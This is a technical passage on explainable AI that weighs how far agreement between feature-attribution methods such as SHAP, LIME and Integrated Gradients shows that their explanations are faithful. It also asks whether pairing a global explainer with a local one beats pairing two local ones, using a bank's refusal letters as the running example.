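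The more often one explainer copies another, the more often they agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show how likely an agreed answer is to be right. Two explainers agree in 76% of cases if one copies the other half the time, but so do two independent explainers that are each right 87% of the time. An agreed answer is right 79% of the time for the copying pair and 99% of the time for the independent pair.

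Agreement is also weaker evidence when both explainers tend to make the same mistake. If both pick the same wrong feature whenever they are wrong, an agreed answer is right only 84% of the time, even if neither copies the other.

### Explainers that do no better than guessing

With five features, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If both explainers are only that accurate, an answer they agree on is also right 20% of the time. If each is right 10% of the time, an answer they agree on is right only 5% of the time, which is less often than either explainer alone.

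*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing on questions that people often use them to answer, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. The proof covers every explainer that meets two conditions. Its attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output for some reference inputs. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution must also depend only on that feature's function. For any such explainer, there are infinitely many pairs of models that have identical attributions for an applicant but respond differently when the applicant's income changes.

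Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a simple example of how this can happen. A model has one feature $x$, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and returns

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$$

The average output is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, which is the maximum, so any change to $x$ would lower the score. The SHAP value is therefore 2, and this person might wrongly conclude from it that raising $x$ further would help. Integrated Gradients would also give 2 if it used the same reference inputs, because there is only one feature and the whole difference from the average is attributed to it. The agreement between the two methods doesn't show whether raising $x$ would help.

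Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a worst-case result about whether a way of reading attributions works for every model that a reasonably flexible neural network can represent. Many trained models may be easier to explain, although the researchers also found failures on average across models, both in theory and on eight standard datasets. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can credit a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and give zero to one that is relevant. This result, too, shows that such models exist, but not how common they are.

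### Mistakes that explainers share

According to DFKI's catalogue, Kumar and colleagues warn that checking one explainer against another may spread the biases they share. Their paper is mostly about Shapley values, not agreement, but the problems it describes show how two explainers can make the same error.

Kumar and colleagues showed that when a model multiplies independent features that each have an average of 0, SHAP divides the output equally among them, whatever their values. Integrated Gradients uses a quite different method but gives the same split if it starts from zero. Suppose $f(x) = x_1x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 10$. The output is 1, and both explainers give each feature 0.5. But raising $x_1$ by 0.1 would double the output, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 would add only 1%. The equal split makes sense as an account of what happens when a feature is missing, because the output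 falls to 0 whichever one is removed. But it doesn't help someone decide which feature to change, and comparing the two explainers wouldn't reveal this problem because they agree.

Duplicated information can also distort both kinds of explanation in the same way. Suppose the bank's table lists both the applicant's postcode and a sales region, and each determines the other. If SHAP uses masking that respects correlations, it splits postcode's −38 points into −19 for each column. With four such columns, each gets −9.5, and late payments, at −12, become the main reason for the refusal. The model still gives every real applicant the same score as before. A global explainer that uses Shapley's rule and the same masking would split postcode's importance in the same way. Adding the columns would therefore make postcode look like a minor feature in both the report and the letter.

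LIME and KernelSHAP share a different weakness. Because they draw missing values at random, both run the model on records that could not exist, so the rigged models described earlier can fool both at once.

### Training a model until its explanations agree

A developer can also produce agreement deliberately. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to predict accurately and, at the same time, to make two explainers agree. During training, each network tried to minimise

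$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{disagreement}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts. They measured disagreement using both the correlation between the two lists of attributions and the correlation between their rankings. The explainers were Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient at the input.

On California housing data, this raised pairwise rank agreement between the two explainers from 87% to 96% on new inputs. Agreement also rose between explainers not used in the training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, and on all three datasets the networks still predicted better than a linear model.

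Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether explanations stayed informative after training for agreement by adding columns of random numbers to the data. A good explainer should ignore these columns because they can't help a model predict. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one random column in its top five for 11.8% of inputs with ordinary training and 9.1% with training for agreement. Random rankings would have put one there more than 98% of the time. For SmoothGrad on a bank's marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. They concluded that training for agreement had not corrupted the explanations.

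If both explainers ignore the random columns, that is reasonable evidence that they haven't stopped tracking the model altogether. It doesn't show that they rank the useful features correctly, because both could still make the same mistake about income and postcode.

Training for agreement also made the networks more linear, which could be a good reason for explanations to agree, since a linear model is easier to explain. But it can't be the whole reason, because when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks about equally linear by penalising large weights instead, agreement hardly improved.

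An auditor can no longer treat agreement between the two trained explainers as evidence that their explanations are faithful, because the developer would have obtained that agreement either way. The same caution applies to methods that choose regions in which explainers agree. The improvement in SmoothGrad and LIME is more convincing evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because all six explainers in the study approximate the model near an input.

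### A local explanation that is not local enough

As in the earlier example of a 40-year-old's postcode, SHAP can credit a feature that matters only for other people. This leakage can also make a local explanation agree with a global one. Suppose 90% of a bank's applicants are new customers. The model gives new customers a score of $2x_1$ and returning customers a score of $x_2$, where $x_1$ is postcode and $x_2$ is income. Each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of everything else. The table shows SHAP's explanation for a returning customer with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

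| | Postcode | Income | Customer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP for this customer | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Average absolute SHAP value, all customers | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The letter and the report both rank postcode first. That ranking is right for the report but wrong for the letter, because the model ignores postcode for returning customers. SHAP reveals postcode before customer type in half of the possible orders, when the customer still has a 90% chance of being new, so postcode gets 0.9 points (half of 0.9 × 2). The local explanation matches the global one because it includes the effect postcode has on new customers.

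Amoukou and Brunel, in *Regional Explanations*, proved that this can happen in any model made of linear pieces, a class that includes many neural networks. They then tested several explainers on models whose workings they knew. The simplest has six features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

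Two features matter for any given input besides $x_6$, which only selects the piece. Amoukou and Brunel counted how many of the two appeared among each explainer's top two features. They repeated this for a model with curved pieces and one with interactions, and averaged over 50 runs. LOCO ("leave out covariates") is a purely global method that measures how much worse predictions become without a feature, and R-LOCO is their regional version.

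| Explainer | Scope | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Pieces with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Local | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | Local | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| LOCO | Global | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| R-LOCO | Regional | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | Regional | 100% | 100% | 94% |

LOCO scored 50% on the linear pieces, as one would expect from a method that identifies the four features that matter overall but not the two that matter in a given piece. The local explainers did only slightly better, or did worse.

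SHAP's 41% is surprisingly low, however. In this model, a feature's exact SHAP value is 0.75 times the feature's value if the feature is in use and 0.25 times if it isn't. Ranking features by these SHAP values should find about 80% of the ones that matter, so leakage alone can't explain the reported figure. The leakage is real, but its practical effect may be smaller than the table suggests. SHAP and LIME each gave an irrelevant feature an average of 12% of the total credit, compared with 2% for R-LOCO.

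R-LOCO works in four steps:

1. Train one model to predict the outputs from all the features, and further models that each leave out one feature.
2. For each record, measure how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. This gives every record a list of importances.
3. Group records with similar lists, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Average the lists within each group, and use the average to explain every record in it. A new record joins the group whose records are closest to it.

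The third step matters most. When R-LOCO instead grouped records by similar feature values, it found 89% of the important features in the linear model, down from 97%. Applicants with similar incomes and ages may fall under different pieces of the model, and very different applicants may fall under the same piece. Mixing records from several pieces in one group causes an error proportional to the share of misplaced records.

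R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, not access to the original model. It trains imitations of that model, so its explanations may miss something the original does.

The clustering can also fail to find the regions. Suppose a model returns $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when $x_1$ is negative, where $x_1$ is equally likely to have either sign and $x_2$ averages 0. Without either feature, the best prediction is 0, so both features get an importance of $x_2^2$ everywhere, and the clustering can't separate the regions. The importances are correct, but they don't show that increasing $x_2$ raises the output in one region and lowers it in the other. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed change in the output to each record's list. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because a record with a negative $x_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ has the same output, −0.5, as one with a positive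 $x_1$ and $x_2 = -0.5$, so their extended lists are still identical.

The true importances are unknown for real data, so Amoukou and Brunel set each explainer's top features to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset, and on California housing data for the three most important features. They also grouped records by their SHAP values and averaged within the groups, but this did no better than ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data. That result fits the leakage account, since SHAP values that mix several pieces of a model don't reliably show which piece applies.

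A more direct remedy is to explain each applicant's score using only inputs close to the applicant's own. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) replaces SHAP's draws from the whole population with small random changes around the applicant's values. It then measures how much the output varies and credits each feature with the amount by which fixing it reduces that variation. In a linear model, this credit depends only on the feature's weight and the size of the random changes, so every applicant gets the same explanation, which also holds for the model as a whole. The local and global explanations agree here because the model applies the same weights to everyone. However, the credits no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

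### Testing explainers against known answers

Researchers can check an explainer without relying on agreement if they know how the model works. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built 2,000 formulas as sums of separate terms, so each term's true contribution was known. They compared these contributions with the output of five explainers, including SHAP, LIME and partial dependence read at individual inputs. SHAP did best. On a neural network for home-equity loans, also built as a sum of separate terms, SHAP's error was 0.001, compared with 0.193 for LIME and 0.761 for partial dependence, on a scale where 0 means the contributions have exactly the right proportions.

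SHAP does so well here and so badly in Amoukou and Brunel's test because Carmichael and Scheirer add up the contributions of features that interact before comparing them with the truth. They do this because the formula doesn't determine how to divide an interaction between features. In the model with two linear pieces, every feature that matters interacts with $x_6$, so their method would put all of them in one group. SHAP's contributions always add up to the right total, so it would get a perfect score even while crediting the wrong features within the group.

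Their results also suggest that the explainers' errors are not independent. All five explainers became less accurate as the formulas gained more features and interactions, so they tend to fail on the same models. Suppose two explainers are right 95% of the time on easy cases and 45% of the time on hard ones, and half of all cases are hard. Each is right 70% of the time overall, and an agreed answer is right 94% of the time. But an agreed answer is right only 73% of the time on hard cases, where an analyst is presumably most likely to want a second opinion.

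Testing explanations against a known answer helps only if that answer describes the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that many tests generate artificial data from a known rule, train a model on it, and treat the rule as the correct explanation. But the model may have learned something else, in which case an explainer that describes the model faithfully would fail the test. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing each dataset with a hand-built model that follows the rule exactly.

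When the truth isn't known in advance, researchers can sometimes measure it by intervening. In the language-model experiment described earlier, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared attributions with the effects of directly changing 116 internal features. In the linear version, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third attribution method had the same scores. They tracked the size of the effects moderately well, with a correlation of 0.26, but not their direction (−0.05). The linear model's weights tracked direction much better, at 0.41. Someone using only the three attribution methods would have seen them agree and had no reason to suspect that they missed the direction.

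### Faithful in what sense?

The calculation at the start assumed that one feature matters most. Whether one does depends on how "matters" is defined, and the standard measures of faithfulness give different results.

Suppose a model's probability of refusing an applicant depends on late payments, debt and postcode as follows:

| Information the model has | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
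| All except late payments | 0.9 |
| All except postcode | 0.5 |
| Late payments only | 0.5 |
| Postcode only | 0.3 |

One explanation attributes the prediction to late payments, and another attributes it to postcode. Sufficiency measures how far the probability falls when only the given feature is kept, and a smaller fall means a more faithful explanation. The probability falls by 0.4 with late payments and by 0.6 with postcode, so late payments is more faithful by this measure. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability falls when the feature is removed, and a larger fall means a more faithful explanation. Removing late payments changes nothing, because debt has the same effect, while removing postcode lowers the probability by 0.4, so postcode is more faithful by this measure.

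*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Either measure can also conflict in this way with a third, infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict changes in the output. The paper argues that these conflicts aren't measurement error. An explanation that gives "postcode" could mean that the refusal depended on postcode or that postcode was enough to produce it, and the explanation doesn't specify which.

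They think the use of an explanation should determine what it means, and they use American credit law to show how far this approach works. US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The official guidance doesn't require any single method for choosing reasons. As examples, it says a lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. These two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

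Sarpong and Commey report that earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular measures of faithfulness, and that the explainer with the highest rank on one measure often had the lowest on another. So an analyst who uses a single faithfulness score to confirm that two explainers are right to agree may only have found a measure that relies on the same assumptions as the explainers. It would be safer to decide first what the explanation is supposed to show, and then choose a measure that tests it.

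### When disagreement tells more than agreement

If two explainers answer the same question and name different features, at least one of them is wrong, even if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the table near the start of this section, the chance that the first explainer is right after a disagreement is 43% at every level of copying, because the two can disagree only when the second hasn't copied the first.

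Agreement loses much more of its value as evidence than disagreement does when one explainer sometimes copies the other. If the explainers are independent, agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by 9.3, but if the second copies the first half the time, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Disagreement divides the odds by 3.1 in both cases. Once the second explainer copies more than about 18% of the time, a disagreement should change the bank's mind more than an agreement.

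Agreement between explainers is most informative when they have little in common. Two runs of SHAP that identify the same feature provide almost no evidence that SHAP is right. Disagreement is most alarming when the explainers are nearly the same. If two runs of SHAP identify different features, neither run can be relied on. Disagreement between very different explainers is harder to interpret because they may measure different things, as partial dependence and SHAP do when features interact.

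A disagreement also gives the analyst something to test. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies this idea to pairs of similarly accurate models. If their explanations name different top features, each model should respond more to its own top feature than the other model does. With one model and two explainers, the bank can change each of the two named features, as in the earlier test, and see which moves the score more. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct approach, and found that once the question is definite, running the model many times can work better than complex attribution methods. Analysts have less reason to run such a test when two explanations agree, although it would have caught the mistake in the returning customer's letter.

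## Whether a global and a local explainer together beat two local ones

A bank that wants a second opinion on a refusal letter can run another local explainer or a global one. A global explainer such as a surrogate tree works differently from SHAP, so the two should make fewer of the same mistakes. But it describes the model's overall behavior rather than a single decision, so a correct global report and a correct letter can name different features, and the bank would then be investigating a false alarm.

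### Adding a global explainer to the probability model

The earlier calculation can show which effect is larger. Suppose again that a refusal depends on five features, and that a local explainer identifies the one that matters most for this applicant with probability 0.7. The second explainer is now global, and identifies the feature that matters most to the model overall, also with probability 0.7. The two explainers' errors are independent, and when either is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other four features. Suppose also that the applicant's most important feature is the model's most important overall in 80% of cases.

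The global explainer usually names the applicant's most important feature by being right about the model when the applicant is typical. Occasionally it does so by being wrong about the model when the applicant is unusual. The total probability is

$$g = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.075 = 0.575$$

So as a check on this letter, the global explainer is worth as much as an independent local explainer that is right 57.5% of the time. Both explainers name the right feature with probability 0.7 × 0.575 = 0.4025, and both name the same wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.425 / 4 = 0.0319. They therefore agree 43% of the time, and when they agree, the probability that they are right about the applicant is

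$$\frac{0.4025}{0.4025 + 0.0319} = 0.93$$

| Second explainer | How often the two agree | An agreed answer is right | If they disagree, the first is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, independent of the first | 51% | 96% | 43% |
| Local, copies the first half the time | 76% | 79% | 43% |
| Global, same top feature in 80% of cases | 43% | 93% | 53% |
| Global, same top feature in 50% of cases | 32% | 86% | 63% |
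| Global, same top feature in 20% of cases | 20% | 70% | 70% |

A global and a local explainer agree less often than two local explainers that copy each other half the time, but their agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is right. When they disagree, the local answer is still right 53% of the time, so their disagreement is weaker evidence of an error.

The mixed pair catches more errors, only partly because it disagrees more often. It disagrees on 89% of the local explainer's wrong answers and 43% of the right ones, compared with 46% and 15% for the copying pair. If the bank also doubted a random third of the copying pair's agreed answers, it would have as many false alarms as with the mixed pair but would catch only 64% of the errors.

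Two local explainers with independent errors do better still, exposing 93% of the wrong answers and casting doubt on only 30% of the right ones. In this model, then, the mixed pair's whole advantage comes from independent errors, and the difference in scope reduces it. If the second local explainer copies the first less than about 6% of the time, agreement between the two is stronger evidence than agreement in the mixed pair. If fewer than one in three applicants are typical, agreement in the mixed pair is weaker evidence than agreement between two local explainers when one copies the other half the time.

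### What the result depends on

The errors of global and local explanations are often not independent. With averaged SHAP or *GLEAMS*, both explanations come from the same source and share its systematic errors.

The calculation also assumes that a local explainer, when wrong, is no more likely to pick the model's overall top feature than any other wrong feature. The returning customer's letter showed that SHAP can be biased toward that feature. If a wrong local explainer always picked it for unusual applicants, an answer the two explainers agree on would be right 87% of the time instead of 93%.

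Agreement is much less reliable for unusual applicants than the average suggests. Even under the original assumptions, an agreed answer is right 96% of the time for typical applicants but only 43% of the time for unusual ones. If local errors lean towards the overall top feature, the figure for unusual applicants drops to 20%. The applicant who complained about postcode is one of the unusual applicants, and the bank can't tell in advance who the others are.

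A bank also has only one report, so any mistake in it affects every comparison. If the report names the right feature for the model, it matches 58% of letters, and an agreed answer is right 97% of the time. If it names the wrong one, it matches 11% of letters, and an agreed answer is right only 33% of the time. A few dozen letters would usually be enough to tell these situations apart, so comparing many letters with the report is a better check on the report than on any single letter. (A low match rate could also mean that applicants differ more than the bank assumed.)

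The bank can partly offset the difference in scope by reading the global explanation at the applicant's values. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation faithful to the whole model would also be faithful at each input, but that it is hard to keep such explanations interpretable for complex models. A small surrogate tree will be wrong about some applicants, but if its errors are independent of SHAP's and spread evenly, the applicant's path through the tree is a better check than the overall ranking as long as the path identifies the right feature more than 57.5% of the time.

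### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared a global-local pair of explainers with a local-local pair on faithfulness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* comes closest, with a language-model experiment that compared local SHAP values with their global average on 100 sentences.

In the nonlinear version, counting only active features, local SHAP ranked the features' importance better than the global average in 27% of sentences, but it did better on the direction of their effects in 92%. This suggests taking the sizes from the global explanation and the signs from the local one, but the study didn't test any combination. Local SHAP's correlation with the true direction was also only 0.09, and it did better mainly because the global average's correlation was −0.44. Both explanations came from SHAP, so they differed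 only in scope.

The study also gives a reason to doubt pairs of explainers with the same scope. Its three attribution methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 in the nonlinear version) far more than they agreed with the measured effects.

### Cross-checking, averaging and choosing

The probability model concerns cross-checking, where the bank keeps one explanation and uses another to decide how much to trust it. Most experiments with several explainers instead average the explanations, or score them and choose the best. Evidence for one of these uses doesn't necessarily support the others.

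Averaging has the clearest theory. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) assumed that a true explanation exists and showed that the average of several explanations has a smaller squared error than a typical one of them. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, gave an exact formula for quality measures based on squared differences:

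$$\text{error of the average} = \text{average error} - \text{diversity}$$

Diversity is the average squared distance between the individual explanations and their average. Including a global explanation can raise the average error by more than it raises diversity. In the bank's refusal, postcode has 64% of the importance. Suppose two local explainers put it at 58% and 68%. Their squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26. Subtracting the diversity of 25 leaves a squared error of 1 for their mean, 63%. If the bank's global report, where postcode has 9%, replaces the second explainer, diversity rises to 600 but the average error rises to 1,530. The mean is then 33.5%, which is less accurate for this applicant than either local explanation and also wrong for the whole model.

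Another version in the 2019 paper divides each feature's average importance by the spread between explainers, so features they disagree about count for less. This makes sense if disagreement is a sign of error. But for the refusal and the report, it would rank postcode fourth of the five features, behind age, because postcode is where the applicant differs most from everyone else.

Decker and colleagues calculate the best weights for each prediction instead of using equal ones. An unhelpful explanation can then get a weight of zero, so adding a global explanation can't make the best possible result worse. The bank would have to estimate the weights from a limited number of model runs, but the resulting loss shrinks as the number of runs grows.

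Decker and colleagues tested this with seven gradient-based explainers of image classifiers, all local. On the VGG16 network, they measured how much explanations changed when the image changed slightly, so lower scores are better. The plain average scored 0.596, worse than the best single explainer (0.515), and the optimised average scored 0.424. They chose the averaging weights to minimise this same measure, so the optimised average's better score is less surprising. The best single explainer was guided backpropagation, which earlier failed the test with random model weights, so a stable explanation can still be unfaithful.

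### AGREE: giving more weight to explainers that agree

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, combined LIME, two versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and MAPLE, which uses a random forest to find similar cases and fits a linear model to them. All five are local. For each input, AGREE works as follows:

1. Each explainer ranks the features for this input and for the other cases in the dataset.
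2. For each pair of explainers, the method finds the cases whose rankings are closest to this input's according to one explainer, and checks whether they are also close according to the other.
3. An explainer whose neighbourhoods match the others' gets more weight.
4. The combined explanation is a weighted average of the rankings.

Pirie and colleagues then used the result to weight the features of a nearest-neighbour predictor, which predicts an outcome from the five most similar cases. They reasoned that good weights should improve its predictions. The table shows the predictor's squared error for the first two of the eight datasets, where lower is better, and its accuracy for the other six.

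| Dataset | No weights | Plain average | AGREE | Best single explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (error) | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.98 | 4.93 |
| Auto MPG (error) | 18.69 | 19.32 | 18.9 | 18.25 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Spam | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cleveland | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Liver | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Glass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wine | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

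AGREE matched or beat the plain average on seven of the eight datasets. (The paper's text lists glass as the exception, but its table shows a tie there and a loss on spam.) It never beat the best single explainer, although nobody would know in advance which one that was. More worryingly, it beat the predictor with no weights on only two datasets, so most of these datasets can't show much about explanation quality. Some gaps are also tiny. The wine dataset has 178 records, so a gap of 0.05 is at most nine wines.

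The predictor had to predict what was true of the case, not the neural network's output, so the outcome measures neither faithfulness nor agreement. A perfectly faithful explanation could score badly if the network had learned something wrong.

AGREE also has a "global" version, but it averages the combined local explanations over the dataset, so it isn't a separate global explainer. It did no better than a plain average.

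A more basic objection to weighting by agreement is that two versions of SHAP will tend to agree because they estimate the same quantity, and each then raises the other's weight. An explainer that works differently gets less weight, even if it is the only one that is right. Pirie's later *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* drops agreement as the basis for the weights because it measured quality only indirectly, and instead weights explainers by how stable they are on realistic variations of the input. The plain and weighted averages did best on infidelity, a direct measure of faithfulness, ahead of the median and of choosing the most stable explainer. All the explainers were still attribution methods. Pirie also plans to reconcile attributions with counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would alter a decision,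 but had not begun that work.

### Combining LIME, SHAP and Anchors

Anchors gives rules instead of attributions, so combining it with LIME and SHAP is a somewhat fairer test of variety. In *Clarity in complexity*, Mitruț, Moise and colleagues (2024) used these three explainers to generate 100 explanations for each instance in six datasets, then clustered and combined them. They also judged the result by the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour predictor. Adding information gain, a measure of how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome in the data, helped their method most. Information gain is global, but it describes the dataset rather than the model, so adding it could improve predictions without making the explanations more faithful to the model.

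Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) did measure faithfulness in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*. They converted each Anchors rule into attributions by counting how many records the rule's range for each feature excludes. They then scored the three explainers on simplicity, stability and faithfulness, and gave those with better scores more weight in a combined ranking. Their faithfulness measure sets one feature at a time to a baseline value and checks whether higher-ranked features change the prediction more. The table shows each method's average position among the four, where 1 is best. It covers random forests on five datasets, with five or ten cases from each.

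| Dataset | Combined | SHAP | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Taiwan credit | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Student depression | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Average | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

On average, the combination was about as faithful as SHAP alone, and few of the differences were statistically significant. SHAP was the most stable on every dataset. The combination did best on simplicity, where it always ranked first or second. Chatterjee and colleagues mainly wanted the combination to avoid the worst score on any measure, but it tied for last on faithfulness on the PAKDD2010 data. It also takes as much computing time as running SHAP several times.

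Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021) had similar trouble beating SHAP in an earlier paper, *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*. They combined LIME and SHAP explanations on an artificial dataset, weighting them by quality scores. Even when stability had most of the weight, only some of the combined explanations were more stable than SHAP's, and overall stability stayed the same or got worse.

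### When voting works

Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, looked for the conditions under which combining explainers helps. They used ten attribution methods, all local, to rank the patches of an image by importance, and combined the rankings by several voting rules. These rules work well in theory if every ranking $\pi$ is an independent, noisy copy of one true ranking $\pi^*$, and large errors are much rarer than small ones:

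$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two rankings, and a larger $\gamma$ means less noise. Xu and colleagues compared voting with all ten explainers against voting with a smaller group, which they chose so that the distances roughly fitted this formula. They then masked the 20 highest-ranked patches and measured the classifier's accuracy. Lower accuracy is better, because masking the patches that matter should reduce it most.

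| | ImageNet photographs | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explainer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Voting with all ten | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Voting with the selected group | 0.30–0.32 | 0.48–0.49 |

Voting with the selected group of explainers was more faithful than the best single explainer, but voting with all the explainers was often less faithful. This evidence is limited, and on a related measure, which counts changes in the predicted class, the best single explainer still won on ImageNet, scoring 0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43 (lower is better).

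The result probably counts against adding a global ranking to the vote. The assumption that mattered most in this experiment was that each ranking is a noisy copy of the correct local one. For an unusual applicant, even a correct global ranking breaks that assumption, because it is a copy of a different ranking.

Xu and colleagues also report that a lack of independence made no meaningful difference. They tested this by training separate models on separate parts of the data and applying the same attribution methods to each. This made the models more independent but did not remove any errors the methods shared. The finding may therefore not undermine the main argument for mixed pairs, because a bank with one model needs the methods to be independent.

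### A pipeline that uses both levels

Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2022) combined a global explainer with a local one in *Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction*. They trained a neural network to classify breast tumours from 30 features, then used explanations to decide which features to keep before extracting rules from the network.

The global explainer, Explainable Layers, inserts a layer, just after the input, that learns one weight per feature. The local explainer, Contextual Importance and Utility, varies each feature of one case and records how much the output can change. Contreras and colleagues averaged the local explainer's results over about 10% of the training cases to rank the features. They removed low-ranked features, retrained the network, and used a third tool, ECLAIRE, to turn the network into rules. Fidelity is the share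 of cases where the rules and the network give the same diagnosis.

| Features kept | Fidelity of the rules | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Those the global explainer ranked highly | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Those the local explainer ranked highly | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Those both ranked highly | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Combining the global and local explainers did worse than using either alone. Their feature rankings were very different, and the local explainer's top feature, "area worst", had a global weight of zero. Only ten features ranked highly in both, and the final rules used just one of them.

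These numbers are only weak evidence against mixed pairs. The test set was a fifth of 569 cases, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.98 is about seven patients. Each row also describes a different retrained network, and the global version kept the extra layer in the network, while the combined version did not. Requiring both explainers to select a feature is only one way to combine them. The main limitation is that Contreras and colleagues had no version with two local explainers, so the experiment can't show whether adding a global explainer to a local one works better than adding a second local one.

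CFIRE's results support choosing an explainer for each model over this kind of intersection. A bank could choose among global candidates in the same way, by checking them against the model's predictions.

### A fair test

A fair test would vary the scope and the method separately, because SHAP and a surrogate tree differ in both. Four pairs are enough:

| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
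| Both local | Two runs of KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients |
| One global, one local | KernelSHAP and averaged KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP and a surrogate tree |

If the probability model is right, agreement should be better evidence in the right column than in the left, and worse evidence in the bottom row than in the top unless the errors are also more independent there.

To compare the two pairings, researchers need models whose most important feature is known for each input. Measures of faithfulness can't replace known answers because they can contradict one another, as *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* notes. The most important feature must also vary between inputs, or a global explainer would have an unfair advantage. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon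 Set*, point out that many tests use a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation for every input, which rewards explainers for giving one global answer. They also warn that tests based on altering features can favour one explainer, since a suitable choice of alterations reproduces LIME or SHAP exactly.

Hand-built models with several customer types would avoid both problems. The researchers could also vary the share of typical applicants from 20% to 100% to see where pairing a global explainer with a local one stops being useful.

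Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE for real models whose correct explanations are unknown. It uses a nearest-neighbour predictor, as AGREE's evaluation did, but to predict the model's output from the features that the explanation ranks highest. This comes much closer to measuring faithfulness, although a feature the model ignores could still score well if it is strongly correlated with one the model uses.

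If the surrogate tree is more accurate than Integrated Gradients, the pair containing the tree may win for that reason alone. Each explainer should therefore be right equally often about its own question. One way to arrange this is to build many models and compare the pairs on those where the explainers happen to be equally accurate. This is better than weakening the more accurate explainer by giving it fewer samples, which adds random errors that the other explainer doesn't share and so makes the pair look more independent than it normally is.

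Every pair should get the same computing budget. A global explanation takes many model runs but is computed only once, while a local one takes new runs for every applicant. Permutation importance for five features and 10,000 records takes about 60,000 model runs, which is only 60 per letter if the bank sends 1,000 letters. A local explainer might need 1,000 runs for each letter. The mixed pair should be allowed to use the runs it saves for a more precise local explanation, and all four pairs should be compared with a single local explainer that gets the whole budget.

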